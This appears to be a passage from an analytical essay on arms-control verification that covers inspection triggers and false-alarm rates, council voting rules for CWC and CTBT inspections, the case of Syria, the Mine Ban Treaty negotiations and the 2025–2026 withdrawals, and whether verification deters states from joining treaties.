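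Small differences in wording could also decide whether a site counted. The BWC *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (2000) contains a proposed definition of a high-containment laboratory with two parts, one about the pathogens the laboratory handles and the other about safety features such as filtered air. The words "or" and "and" both appear in brackets between the two parts. With "and", a secret laboratory that handled dangerous pathogens without proper filters would not have met the definition. The draft also let each state decide which pathogens were dangerous enough.

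The chairman's compromise text of 2001 used workforce size as the trigger for declaring some kinds of defence research. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen 2001) reports that a state would declare facilities with more than 15 staff, or with 15 person-years of work. If it had none that large, the limit dropped to two. A laboratory with ten staff might therefore go undeclared in a country with a big programme but not in a country with a small one. Some delegations feared that this would treat the two groups of states unequally.

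### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate trigger will mostly flag innocent sites if violations are rare. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 sites violate a treaty, and that a trigger catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. On average it flags

0.90 × 2 = 1.8 violators

and

0.02 × 998 ≈ 20 compliant sites

That makes about 22 flagged sites. The trigger is still informative, because a flag raises the chance that a site is in violation from 0.2 per cent to about 8 per cent. But inspectors who visit every flagged site will find nothing wrong at about eleven out of twelve.

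False alarms burden compliant states. If inspectors stay at each site for 84 hours, the normal limit for a challenge inspection under the CWC, they will spend a total of 70 days at the 20 innocent ones. Each owner has to interrupt work, hide unrelated secrets and live with the suspicion. The burden also grows with the size of a country's industry. A country with 300 compliant sites can expect six false alarms, while one with ten will probably have none.

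Combining criteria reduces false alarms. Suppose the treaty allows an inspection only if a site also fails a second test, which has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it. Together, the tests flag an average of 1.6 violators and only 0.4 compliant sites, so four in five flagged sites are violators. But the chance of catching a given violator falls from 90 to 81 per cent.

Real criteria are seldom independent. Of the 44 Italian facilities that worked with listed pathogens, 17 could also produce microbes. If a second criterion likewise kept 17 of every 44 false alarms, about eight innocent sites would remain, and only about 17 per cent of flagged sites would be guilty. That share is twice what a single test gives, but far below what independent tests would give.

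Good intelligence helps more, because it leaves fewer sites to suspect from the start. Suppose a defector narrows the search to ten sites, with a violation at one of them. If the original trigger then flags a given site among the ten, there is about an 83 per cent chance that the violation is there.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what a flag leads to. Twenty would do little harm if each only obliged the owner to fill in a form, but a lot if each led to a public accusation. Both the CWC and the CTBT therefore encourage members to ask for an explanation first. A suspected state has ten days to answer under the CWC and 48 hours under the CTBT. A convincing answer can clear an innocent site without a visit, but ten days also give a guilty state time to clean up, so neither treaty makes the accuser wait for an answer before requesting an inspection.

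### Red lights and green lights

Once a member has requested an inspection, other states may be able to stop it. Rissanen describes two rules that diplomats distinguished at the BWC talks. A red-light rule lets the inspection go ahead unless a council of member states votes to stop it, while a green-light rule requires the council to vote in favour first.

Under the CWC's red-light rule, the 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request. The council must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope, and three quarters of all its members must vote against the inspection. That takes 31 votes, so any 11 members can prevent the council from stopping the inspection by voting for it, abstaining or being absent.

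Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may vote on whether to stop the inspection. If both sit on the council and the three-quarters majority is still calculated from all 41 members, opponents of the inspection need 31 of the remaining 39 votes. The exclusion doesn't hurt the accuser, because it would not have voted to stop an inspection it requested.

The test ban has a green-light rule, under which at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request, according to the treaty text that CTBTO publishes. Any 22 members can block the inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away. North America and Western Europe have ten seats between them, so a request that all ten support still needs 20 votes from other regions.

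The two rules can give opposite results even when opinion is split the same way. Suppose that 40 per cent of a council favours an inspection, 30 per cent opposes it and 30 per cent would rather not take sides. In the CWC's council, about 12 members would vote to stop the inspection, far short of the 31 needed, so it would go ahead. In the CTBT's council, about 20 members would vote for the inspection, too few to approve it.

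Supporters of a CTBT inspection need to keep their coalition together after the first vote. The inspectors report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the whole council, 26 members, votes to end it. The inspectors need 26 votes in favour to drill or to stay beyond the normal 60 days, and an extension lets them stay for up to 130 days in total.

The chairman's draft for the BWC used both rules, according to Rissanen. The table sets them beside the two treaties.

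| Type of inspection | What the council votes on | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| CWC challenge inspection | Stopping it | 31 of 41 |
| CTBT on-site inspection | Approving it | 30 of 51 |
| BWC draft: alleged use of biological weapons on the accuser's own territory | Stopping it | Three quarters |
| BWC draft: investigation of a suspect facility | Approving it | A majority |
| BWC draft: visit to clear up a doubtful declaration, if the host has not offered one | Approving it | Two thirds, if there is no consensus |

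Under this draft, an investigation was easiest to start after an attack, when the victims were already evidence that someone had the weapons. It was harder to start against a secret plant like those of the Soviet programme. Visits to clear up a declaration took even longer to arrange. A state had 30 days to answer questions in writing. Meetings followed, and if the organisation's head then suggested a visit, the state had another 21 days to offer one before the matter went to the council. A reluctant government could therefore delay a visit by at least 51 days, which was more than enough time to empty a laboratory.

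### Abusive requests and political obstruction

Reasonable fears led many western delegations at the BWC talks to want red-light rules throughout, and many delegations from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, to prefer green-light rules.

Those who want a green-light rule, under which an inspection needs approval before it starts, worry that a state might request one to learn a rival's secrets, disrupt its industry or damage its reputation. The infiltration of the UN inspectors in Iraq shows that inspections can be used for spying even when an international body runs them. To discourage abuse, the CWC requires its council to consider afterwards whether the accuser misused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost. That penalty may not deter a rich state, and it comes after the inspectors have left.

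Those who want a red light worry that a violator's allies will protect it. A vote improves on the trigger only if council members vote according to the evidence. If the council blocks two out of three requests for reasons unrelated to guilt, the number of innocent sites inspected in the earlier example falls from 20 to about 7, but still only 8 per cent of inspected sites are guilty. The chance of catching a violator falls from 90 to 30 per cent, even if every inspection that goes ahead succeeds. In the first example of the deterrence condition, cheating breaks even at exactly 30 per cent. A violator with many allies would gain from cheating, because the council would block more than two thirds of the requests against it.

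A council with only 12 hours to decide can hardly examine evidence, so the CWC's rule can only stop requests that are obviously abusive. The CTBT's council has four days, all its members can see the sensor data, and the organisation's Director-General asks the suspected state for an explanation, due within 72 hours. Delay also matters less for a nuclear test, since a state can't move the site of an underground explosion. For weapons that a state can move or destroy in a day, a green-light rule gives the state too much time. Limiting what inspectors can learn on site is a better protection against abuse.

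### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) limits inspectors' access through a procedure called "managed access". If one member accuses another of making nerve agent at an undeclared factory, the convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable for the inspection. The hours below count from when the inspectors land.

1. Before they land, the accuser names the country, the airport, the type of site, its concern and the evidence. It can keep the exact location back for a while, but the host must have it at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. None of them may be a citizen of either country. The accuser can propose an observer, whom the host may refuse, though the final report will mention the refusal.
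2. In the first 24 hours, the host either accepts the perimeter that the accuser has drawn around the site or proposes another. By hour 12 it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
3. By hour 36, the host brings the inspectors to the perimeter. They watch the exits, film the traffic and take samples of air, soil and waste water from a strip up to 50 metres wide. They can also check departing vehicles, except private cars, but may not search people.
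4. The two sides have up to 72 hours at the site to agree on the perimeter. If they fail, the host's version stands. By hour 108 at the latest, the host must give access to the area that the accuser asked for.
5. The host briefs the inspectors and points out what it considers sensitive. The inspectors draw up a plan, and the two sides negotiate how far they may go in each place. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present.
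6. If the host keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show that it has nothing to do with the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.
7. The inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to an extension. The host sees a draft report and can ask the OPCW not to circulate unrelated confidential information. The report also assesses how much access and cooperation the host gave.

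The host may also ask inspectors to pick a sample of the buildings instead of entering all of them. Because the inspectors choose, the host can't steer them away from a building that contains forbidden work, but they may miss it by chance. If they pick 5 of 20 buildings and only one contains forbidden work, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding it. If three do, the chance of finding at least one rises to 60 per cent. The host still has to show by other means that the remaining buildings contain no forbidden work.

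The weak point is the timetable. Even at the shortest notice, an undeclared site has five days between the warning and the first inspector's entry. Nobody has to record what leaves during the first 24 hours, and for up to 24 hours after that, the only record may be the suspected state's own. Inspectors reach most declared chemical sites within 24 hours of landing and enter after a briefing of no more than three hours, so the slowest procedure applies where a violator is most likely to hide. Five days may not be enough to remove every chemical trace from walls and ventilation filters, but it is enough to move gas cylinders off the site.

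Negotiations over the perimeter take time but shouldn't put any building out of reach. In the 2020 article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden, a law student, expects a hostile host to offer a much narrower perimeter than the accuser wants. The annex forbids this, because any alternative must include the whole original area. A host can gain more by proposing a larger perimeter, which keeps inspectors farther from the important buildings during the negotiations. Greengarden also mentions this tactic, and warns that without precise intelligence, inspectors may struggle to find what they are looking for in a large area.

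### Why nobody used it in Syria

The OPCW carried out about 6,600 routine inspections between April 1997 and October 2017. When Greengarden wrote, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, even in Syria, where one seemed most justified.

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013 under Russian pressure, weeks after a sarin attack that killed more than 1,400 people by the US government's count. It declared 1,308 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the last of them left the country by June 2014. But chemical attacks continued, and Kenneth Ward, then the American ambassador to the OPCW, called Syria's declaration "grossly incomplete". In April 2018 a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites, firing 76 missiles at one of them, the Barzah research centre near Damascus.

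OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah twice under a special decision of the Executive Council and had found no violation. Greengarden thinks those visits may have been too easy to prepare for. The OPCW announced the first one on 19 January 2017. Syria postponed it on security grounds and let the inspectors in on 25 February, but they did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have given Syria much less notice and included monitoring of the exits and possibly an American observer. He argues that the three governments had enough information to request one, since they had enough to bomb the site.

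The council's vote was not the obstacle. Greengarden counts twelve members that would probably have supported a request, one more than necessary. He and the experts he cites discuss several other reasons for holding back:

- Syria might have refused to let the inspectors in. This would have been illegal, but the OPCW has no means of forcing its way into a site, and an open refusal would have damaged the whole procedure.
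- Syria might have answered with a request to inspect the accuser. Greengarden suggests that several states could make the first request together to spread the risk.
- The accuser would have had to hand over its evidence and might have exposed its sources. The analyst Jonathan Tucker offered this as a reason why the United States never requested an inspection of Iran, which it accused in 2000 of still making chemical weapons.
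- Syria could have argued that the accuser must first exhaust every form of consultation. China, Iran and Russia had read the treaty in this way. The European Union disagreed, and the text supports the EU, since it says only that members "should, whenever possible" try to clarify the matter first.

Greengarden is too confident about some of these. He expects the council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous, but that would also take 31 votes. The same rule that stops Syria's friends from blocking an American request would let a Syrian request proceed if 11 members declined to oppose it. He also argues that the many videos of attacks made secret intelligence unnecessary. But a request to inspect a particular building has to be about what is inside it, and the videos showed only that someone had used chemical weapons in a town.

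An inspection that found nothing might also have helped Syria. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, said that if the OPCW investigated attacks and found nothing, Russia would have an argument against the organisation. The risk was greater with chlorine, because it has many civilian uses and counts as a chemical weapon only if someone intends to use it as one. A store of it at a research centre would therefore have proved little. Inspectors face the same difficulty at a vaccine plant.

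The three accusing governments also had other ways of getting inspectors into Syria. A 2013 UN Security Council resolution already required Syria to give inspectors immediate access to any site. The OPCW could also investigate the scene of an attack, although its fact-finding team did not try to establish who was responsible. A challenge inspection would have added detailed procedures and deadlines, but no new way to make Syria comply.

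### Whether an unused right can deter

Greengarden thinks challenge inspections can deter only if states show they are willing to request them. The deterrence condition partly supports this view. The chance of exposure, p, is the product of three chances: that somebody requests an inspection, that it goes ahead, and that it finds the violation. If nobody will ever request one, p is zero.

A potential violator has to estimate the first factor from past behaviour. One old formula for this, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that something will happen next time at

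(s + 1)/(n + 2)

where n is the number of past occasions and s the number of times it happened. Take Iran in 2000 and Syria as two occasions on which a request seemed justified and nobody made one. The estimate is then 1/4. If every requested inspection goes ahead and exposes the violator 80 per cent of the time, p is 0.20, below the 0.30 needed in the first example. If a third case did lead to a request, the estimate would rise to 2/5 and p to 0.32. Two dissimilar cases are a thin basis for any estimate, but the calculation shows how much one actual request could change a violator's expectations.

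A lack of requests doesn't by itself show that the right to request an inspection has failed, because if the right deterred everyone, there would be no violations to inspect. The right also makes cheating harder even if nobody uses it, because a government can't build a large undeclared plant and rely on the law to keep inspectors out. The government has to plan for a visit at short notice, perhaps by working on a smaller scale or keeping stocks where it can move them quickly.

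Syria is a poor test of this kind of deterrence because challenge inspections exist mainly to expose hidden weapons, and Syria used its weapons in public. The governments that bombed it had no doubt about its guilt but lacked an effective response. The American missile strike of 2017 and the allied strikes of 2018 did not make the Syrian government admit anything, and a critical report from the OPCW would probably have worried it less than the strikes did. In the deterrence condition, L was small, so even certain detection might not have stopped the attacks.

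The yearly quotas of visits under the INF Treaty and New START became routine. A government could use its quota without accusing anyone, so it didn't have to reveal its sources or worry about insulting the host. To request a CWC challenge inspection, however, a government has to make a formal accusation in front of the Executive Council and be ready for the political consequences.

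## Whether verification keeps states from joining

A government that would never request an inspection may still fear having to admit one, and it can avoid that by staying out of the treaty. Diplomats have used this risk, the deterrence of accession, to argue for treaties with little or no verification. Their argument has three premises:

1. Verification makes membership more costly, because it brings paperwork, fees, interruptions and the exposure of secrets.
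2. Some states are so undecided about joining that the extra cost keeps them out.
3. Their absence harms the treaty more than weak checking would.

The first premise leaves out a benefit. Verification also makes membership more valuable, because each member can be surer that the others comply. Let b be what an unverified treaty is worth to a state, v the cost of verification to that state, and g the value of the extra assurance. The state joins if

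b + g − v > 0

Suppose v is 1 and g is 0.4. With or without verification, a state with a b of 3 joins and a state with a b of −3 stays out. Verification keeps out only the states whose b lies between 0 and 0.6. A government may therefore dislike inspections intensely and still make the same decision about joining. If g is larger than v, verification brings in states that would otherwise stay out.

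Whether the third premise holds depends partly on how many states verification keeps out. Suppose 100 states would join an unverified treaty and 80 of them would comply, while 95 per cent of the members of a verified treaty would comply. If verification keeps out 15 states, about 81 of the remaining 85 comply, slightly more than under the unverified treaty. If it keeps out 20, only 76 comply.

Counting states in this way makes more sense for some weapons than for others. A landmine mostly harms people near it, so each member that gives up mines does some good whatever the others do. A secret nuclear arsenal can threaten every state that has disarmed, so one hidden violator may do more harm than 20 states outside the treaty that never wanted the weapon.

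The effect of deterring a state also depends on a treaty's rules for entry into force. The Mine Ban Convention needed ratification by any 40 states, so no single state could block it by staying out. The CTBT needs ratification by all 44 states it names, so a verification rule that deterred one of them would stop the treaty from taking effect.

### The mine-ban talks of 1997

In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. Only about 50 governments publicly supported a total ban at the time, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998). Maslen and Herby both took part in the final talks on behalf of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

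The dispute over verification began at a meeting in Vienna in February 1997. Some governments saw the mine ban as a humanitarian treaty, like the Geneva Conventions, and thought it needed little or no verification. Others worried about the security of states that gave up their mines and wanted procedures like those in earlier disarmament treaties. The ICRC favoured as much verification as possible and wanted an independent body to investigate credible reports of mine use, but it urged governments not to let the question delay the ban. It said states had largely respected earlier bans on particular weapons, although those bans had no verification.

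The precedents the ICRC cited, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned only the use of weapons. The mine ban treaty also covered production, trade and stockpiles, which are easier to hide than use, so the precedents support only the treaty's ban on use.

Saint Lucia, speaking for the Organization of American States, gave a different reason for avoiding traditional verification. Central American countries were keen to report on their mines because they wanted help clearing them, and Saint Lucia thought this cooperation would work better than trying to "catch" violators.

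Germany favoured stronger verification and hosted a meeting solely on that subject in Bonn on 24 and 25 April, for which it circulated an options paper. The 121 countries that attended divided much as they had in Vienna. One government suggested a fact-finding commission that would work with the suspected state's cooperation, and the chairman's summary mentioned fact-finding missions as a possibility.

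At the next conference, in Brussels in June, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland said that detailed verification was not essential in a mainly humanitarian treaty and might even dissuade states from joining. Australia took the other side, but it also argued from membership. It wanted a disarmament treaty that every state would join, and suggested that the Ottawa text might turn out to be a "permanent partial solution". Uruguay asked for effective verification so that the treaty would not become a mere expression of good intentions.

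Norway, Sweden and Switzerland were predicting how other governments would behave. Maslen and Herby do not report that any undecided government said it would refuse to join because of inspections. Mexico, the fiercest opponent of verification at the final talks in Oslo, argued against it on grounds other than membership. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) reports that Mexico argued partly from legal principle and partly that verification would not work.

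### Reports and fact-finding missions

The negotiators settled on a compromise. Each member reports to the UN Secretary-General within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force for it, and then every year by 30 April. It lists its stockpiles, known minefields, the mines it has destroyed and those it keeps for training. If another member doubts its compliance, the procedure is as follows:

1. The doubting state sends a request for clarification through the Secretary-General, and the suspected state has 28 days to answer.
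2. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the doubting state can wait for the yearly meeting or propose a special one. A special meeting needs the support of a third of the members within 14 days, and then takes place within another 14.
3. The meeting can send a fact-finding mission by majority vote if it cannot reach consensus.
4. The mission gives at least 72 hours' notice. It can stay for 14 days, with no more than seven at any one site, unless the parties agree otherwise.

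A suspected state may therefore have 56 days before the meeting opens, and the meeting has no deadline for its decision. In a CWC challenge inspection, inspectors enter after about five days. *The Ottawa Convention on Landmines in Two Perspectives* (Hayashi 2006) concludes that a state could probably hide its mines or a production site in the time available. The treaty also has no procedure for a member that ignores the meeting's advice. A diplomat who spoke to Velin thought that, because mines are easy to make, smuggle and hide, the rules went too far on production and stockpiles, which nobody could track, and not far enough on finding out who was laying mines.

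In December 1997, 121 governments signed the mine ban treaty in Ottawa. Its light verification procedures may have helped, but the same states might have signed a stricter treaty. One small case suggests that some worries about verification did not affect the decision to join. Mauritius told the Oslo conference that reporting could cause practical problems where mines lay in disputed territory, but three months later it was one of the first three states to ratify.

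The compromise helped more clearly by saving time. Hayashi writes that the negotiators accepted it because they did not want to prolong the talks. Otherwise, the talks might have failed, as those on the BWC protocol did. Detailed verification can keep every state out of a treaty by preventing governments from finishing the text.

### The states that stayed out

The most militarily important governments rejected the ban itself. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* reports that the United States wanted to keep mines in Korea, exempt some anti-tank weapons that contained anti-personnel mines, and strengthen the treaty's transparency measures. It left the talks when the other governments refused its final proposals. The United States, the most prominent state to stay out, had therefore wanted more transparency than the draft provided, though it is impossible to say whether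 stronger measures alone would have changed its decision.

Delegates told Velin that China and Russia would not sign any unambiguous ban in the foreseeable future. But one senior source said that the wording on verification, along with the definition of a mine, had driven away Russia, China and India. He objected that the verification system was too loose, so if he was right, weak verification helped keep those states out.

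An annex to the Meeting of the States Parties' *Siem Reap Angkor* (2025) sets out the positions of the 31 states then outside the treaty, and none of them names verification as its reason for staying out. More than half refer to borders, self-defence or an unresolved conflict. Egypt and Libya complain that the treaty doesn't make the states that laid mines on their soil pay for removing them. Laos cites a lack of money and staff, and Russia cites technical, organisational and financial issues.

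Some of these statements count against the objection. Morocco submits a voluntary report every year but will not join until the Western Sahara dispute is settled, so the reporting duty is not keeping it out. Armenia said in 1997 that its membership depended on its neighbours joining and complying. For a state in that position, better verification would raise g, the value of assurance.

This evidence is limited because the treaty's verification is so light that a government is unlikely to give it as a reason for staying out. Countries that accept yearly reports might still have refused inspectors with a right to enter their military depots. Some of the statements are also more than 20 years old, and a government with something to hide may talk about its borders rather than admit it.

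### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Five members of the Mine Ban Treaty announced in 2025 that they would leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December of that year, and Finland and Poland left early in 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) puts the number of parties before the withdrawals at 166. Lebanon has since joined, and the current total is 162, according to *Landmines* (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

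All five governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine when explaining their withdrawal. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said that leaving would give the armed forces more freedom to choose their weapons, according to the Free Press Journal's *Lithuania, Latvia & Estonia Officially Submit Withdrawal Notices From Ottawa Convention*. The three Baltic states had been subject to the reporting duty for about 20 years. Finland was still reporting in 2025, when it listed 15,509 mines kept for training. Nothing in these governments' explanations suggests that verification influenced their decisions.

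Stronger verification would not have kept them in either. It would have given them more information about other members, but the threat came from Russia, which never joined. The invasion lowered b, the value of the ban itself.

The treaty's withdrawal rule probably did affect the timing. Withdrawal takes six months, and a state that is at war at the end of that period remains a member until the war ends. The negotiators borrowed this restriction from humanitarian law, because a rule for wartime is of little use if a government can drop it when a war begins. Ukraine therefore cannot legally leave while it is fighting. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) argues that Russia's neighbours withdrew early to avoid the same position.

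Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and it has since made and used new mines. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. They didn't need inspectors to discover any of this, so the case shows a lack of enforcement.

Lebanon, by contrast, joined on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict, although it had cited its security situation as an obstacle since the early 2000s (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). It now has to file its first report.

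### Comparing the memberships

If verification strongly deterred states from joining, treaties with intrusive inspections should have fewer members than treaties without them. The main multilateral treaties show no such pattern. The figure for the Mine Ban Convention is from November 2026, and the others are from 2025.

| Treaty | Parties | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Routine inspections, challenge inspections |
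| NPT | About 190 | IAEA inspections in states without nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost 190 | No inspections |
| CTBT | 178 ratifications, not in force | Sensors, with on-site inspection once in force |
| Mine Ban Convention | 162 | Yearly reports, fact-finding missions by vote |

Inspectors enter private factories under the CWC, yet nearly every state is a member, so intrusive verification does not always prevent wide membership. This does not show that verification has no effect on membership, because the treaties differ in too many other ways.

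Many armies still consider mines useful for guarding a border, while few governments had much use for chemical weapons by the 1990s. Syria joined the CWC under Russian pressure, so we can infer little from its membership about how it viewed inspectors. The BWC has also had over 20 years longer to gain members than the CWC or the mine ban. And once nearly every state has joined a treaty, we can't tell from the total how many of them hesitated.

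Negotiators also choose verification rules with membership in mind. If they drop inspections whenever they expect states to refuse them, the refusals never happen, and comparing treaty memberships will not reveal verification's effect on joining. Negotiators made such a choice in the mine-ban talks.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including the number of verification methods, how far inspectors may go and whether an inspection starts automatically. START I, New START and the INF Treaty scored between 54 and 59, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 49, and the BWC scored 19. Among these agreements, those with many members generally had weaker verification, even when the weapons were equally dangerous.

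This fits the idea that negotiators weaken verification to attract members. But Wan and colleagues suggest another cause: the United States and the Soviet Union were equally able to demand strict terms from each other. The scores come from a two-day research event and depend on weights the team chose. They describe treaty texts and were not matched with data on who joined, so they cannot show why a state stayed out.

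A better test would keep the weapon and the treaty the same and change only the verification. The IAEA's Additional Protocol comes close. It is a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access than the basic NPT inspections. About 140 states have brought it into force, roughly 50 fewer than belong to the NPT. Some of the remaining states are small, with hardly any nuclear material and few officials to handle the paperwork, so they may not have refused on principle. But a few, such as Brazil, have deliberately accepted the basic inspections and rejected the stronger ones. This is the clearest evidence that more intrusive verification can reduce participation.

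### Depth against breadth

Political scientists discuss the same problem as a choice between depth and breadth. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom define a treaty's depth as how much it changes what states would have done without it. They argue that high compliance often means only that a treaty requires little of states. Deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat and so need stronger enforcement.

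The mine ban required little change from many of its first members. The Arms Control Association estimated in 1997 that landmines did not affect nearly three quarters of the expected signatories. The ban required much more of a country like Finland, which has a long border with Russia and wanted mines to defend it. The states that withdrew were those for which the ban had become burdensome, so the number of members had overstated how much the treaty was restraining them.

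In a 1998 article, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend starting with a small group of committed states and admitting others later. A large founding group would have to agree on terms that its least willing members could accept.

The mine-ban talks followed a similar course. Only governments that had endorsed the goal of a total ban could vote in Oslo, and they could decide any question by a two-thirds majority instead of by consensus. Hayashi calls the absence of the major powers regrettable but necessary for an absolute ban. Membership has grown since, but the major powers that stayed out in 1997 still have not joined. A treaty that starts small can attract hesitant states over time but may never persuade determined opponents.

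Michael Gilligan argues that a treaty does not always have to choose between more members and stricter terms. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), he shows that this trade-off arises in models that require all members to adopt the same policy. If members can take on different duties, a treaty can admit a reluctant state without lowering the standard for the rest.

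Suppose three states have 100 weapons each and are willing to destroy 90, 80 and 20 of them. If all three must accept the same cut, they can agree on at most 20 each, a total of 60. The first two could do better alone by destroying 80 each, a total of 160. If each state destroys as many as it is willing to, the total is 190, and including the third state does not reduce it.

Gilligan's solution is harder to apply to verification than to the size of a cut. If one state accepts fewer inspections, the others know less about what it is doing and may refuse to disarm. The NPT's unequal inspection duties made it possible to include the nuclear powers, but other members have resented the inequality ever since. Different duties work best when a state's exemption does not threaten other states, as with a longer deadline for clearing old minefields.

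### When absence is useful

A state's absence isn't necessarily a loss, because a state that would have joined and cheated may do less harm outside the treaty. In Oslo, some observers saw the provision for fact-finding missions as a warning to governments not to sign unless they were serious.

Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) supports this idea. She examined a commitment under International Monetary Fund rules not to restrict certain international payments. Countries that accepted it restricted payments less often than others did, but most of this apparent effect disappeared once she allowed for differences that existed before they accepted. The commitment had mainly selected countries that were already likely to comply. Beth Simmons, whose earlier study von Stein was criticising, replied with Daniel Hopkins that they still found a real effect when they compared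 similar countries.

In the earlier example of 100 states, 80 comply with the unverified treaty and 20 cheat. If verification keeps out 15 of the cheats and changes no state's behaviour, 80 of the remaining 85 members comply. Selection alone has then raised the compliance rate from 80 to 94 per cent, without leading any state to give up weapons.

Screening can still be useful because members can trust each other more and know to watch the states outside. Signing the BWC made the Soviet Union's intentions look peaceful while it built up a secret programme. If inspections had kept it out, other governments might have been more suspicious.

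But the argument works only if verification deters cheats more than honest states. Cheats risk exposure, but an honest state also has a reason to refuse if it has secrets unrelated to the treaty. If the 15 states that stay away in the example are all honest, only 65 of the 85 members comply. Managed access therefore helps by giving honest states less reason to refuse and making a refusal more suspicious.

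### Ways of easing the problem

An optional protocol keeps reluctant states in the basic treaty. Brazil joined the NPT in 1998 and admits inspectors from the IAEA and from an agency it runs jointly with Argentina. It rejects the Additional Protocol partly because the nuclear powers have not disarmed, and its 2008 defence strategy made further commitments conditional on their disarmament. Brazil also objects on grounds of sovereignty and wants to protect the design of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. During a dispute with the IAEA in 2004, it kept them behind screens, and the two sides eventually compromised on what inspectors could see.

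If the Additional Protocol had been compulsory, Brazil might have accepted it or stayed out of the NPT altogether. The IAEA now inspects Brazil's declared plants but has less access elsewhere. Because the protocol is voluntary, a state can refuse the extra checks just when others most want them. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006, resumed under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped again in 2021.

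Phased duties suit states that are willing to comply but need time. The first Austrian draft of the mine ban gave members one year to destroy their stockpiles and five to clear their minefields. Several governments said this was unrealistic, and negotiators feared that heavily mined countries would stay out rather than break the treaty from the start. The final text allows four years for stockpiles and ten for minefields, with extensions of up to ten years for clearance. The yearly reports let other members see whether a state that asks for more time is making progress.

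The negotiators did not extend this flexibility to the ban on use. The United States asked for a nine-year delay to some provisions, partly so that it could keep mines in Korea, and the other countries refused. A delay does little harm to the treaty if a state can't yet comply, but if the state doesn't want to comply, the delay suspends the ban where it matters most. The same distinction could apply to verification. A poor country might need several years to set up a reporting system, but a country with a large secret stockpile could use those years to hide it.

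Technical aid addresses the same lack of capacity. The mine ban gives members a right to seek help with clearance and requires those "in a position to do so" to provide it. Mongolia asked for assistance while preparing to join, and Laos said that continued support would help it join. Aid is unlikely to persuade India, which wants mines for its borders. Egypt has also complained that the help depends too much on donors' goodwill.

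Trade limits encourage states to join a treaty by making it more expensive to stay out. Since 2000, CWC members have not been allowed to trade chemicals on the second of the treaty's three lists with non-members. American chemical companies lobbied for ratification in 1997, partly because they feared losing exports, and the Senate approved the treaty days before it entered into force. The trade limits may help explain why the CWC has so many members despite its inspections. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, similarly made the Additional Protocol a condition of supplying enrichment technology, but an exception let Brazil and Argentina rely on their joint agency instead.

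Such limits work only if there is a legal trade that members can withhold from non-members. The Mine Ban Convention forbids its members to transfer mines to anyone except for destruction or for training in clearance, so access to the mine trade can't be a reward for joining. Trade limits and aid also weaken screening, because a government may join for the money while planning to cheat. A treaty that attracts members this way needs stronger verification than one whose members joined only because they wanted the ban.

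## The objection from sovereignty

Some governments refuse inspectors regardless of the trade or aid that membership would bring, arguing that foreign inspection usurps a state's authority over its territory, law or citizens. This sovereignty objection applies even if inspection reveals no secrets. Brazil, for example, cites sovereignty in opposing the Additional Protocol, but it also wants to hide its centrifuges.

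People use the word for several different complaints:

- **Territory:** a state decides who may enter its land and what they may do there, and an inspector with a right of entry takes that decision away.
- **Domestic law:** a treaty may oblige officials to do something their constitution forbids, such as searching a private factory without a warrant.
- **Equality:** a treaty that makes some states admit inspectors and exempts others treats them as having different rights.

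A remedy for one complaint may not address another. For example, a warrant procedure can protect factory owners, but it won't satisfy a government that resents its rival's exemption.

Critics of governments also use the word "sovereignty" for complaints unrelated to inspection. After the Obama administration began reviewing American landmine policy in 2009, the Heritage Foundation argued that the process that created the Mine Ban Convention threatened national sovereignty by shifting authority from democratic states to unaccountable campaign groups. Changing the treaty's verification rules would not have answered this objection.

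### An inspector who learns nothing else

A thought experiment can separate an honest government's fear of espionage from its objection on grounds of sovereignty. In it, an inspector can enter any building but can report only whether the site complies with the treaty, and he forgets everything else as he leaves. An honest government that fears only espionage would let him in. If an honest government still refuses, it is objecting on grounds of sovereignty, because he enters without its permission, no judge has approved the search, or he doesn't inspect its rivals. A government that is violating the treaty would refuse him too, so a refusal doesn't show whether a state is honest.

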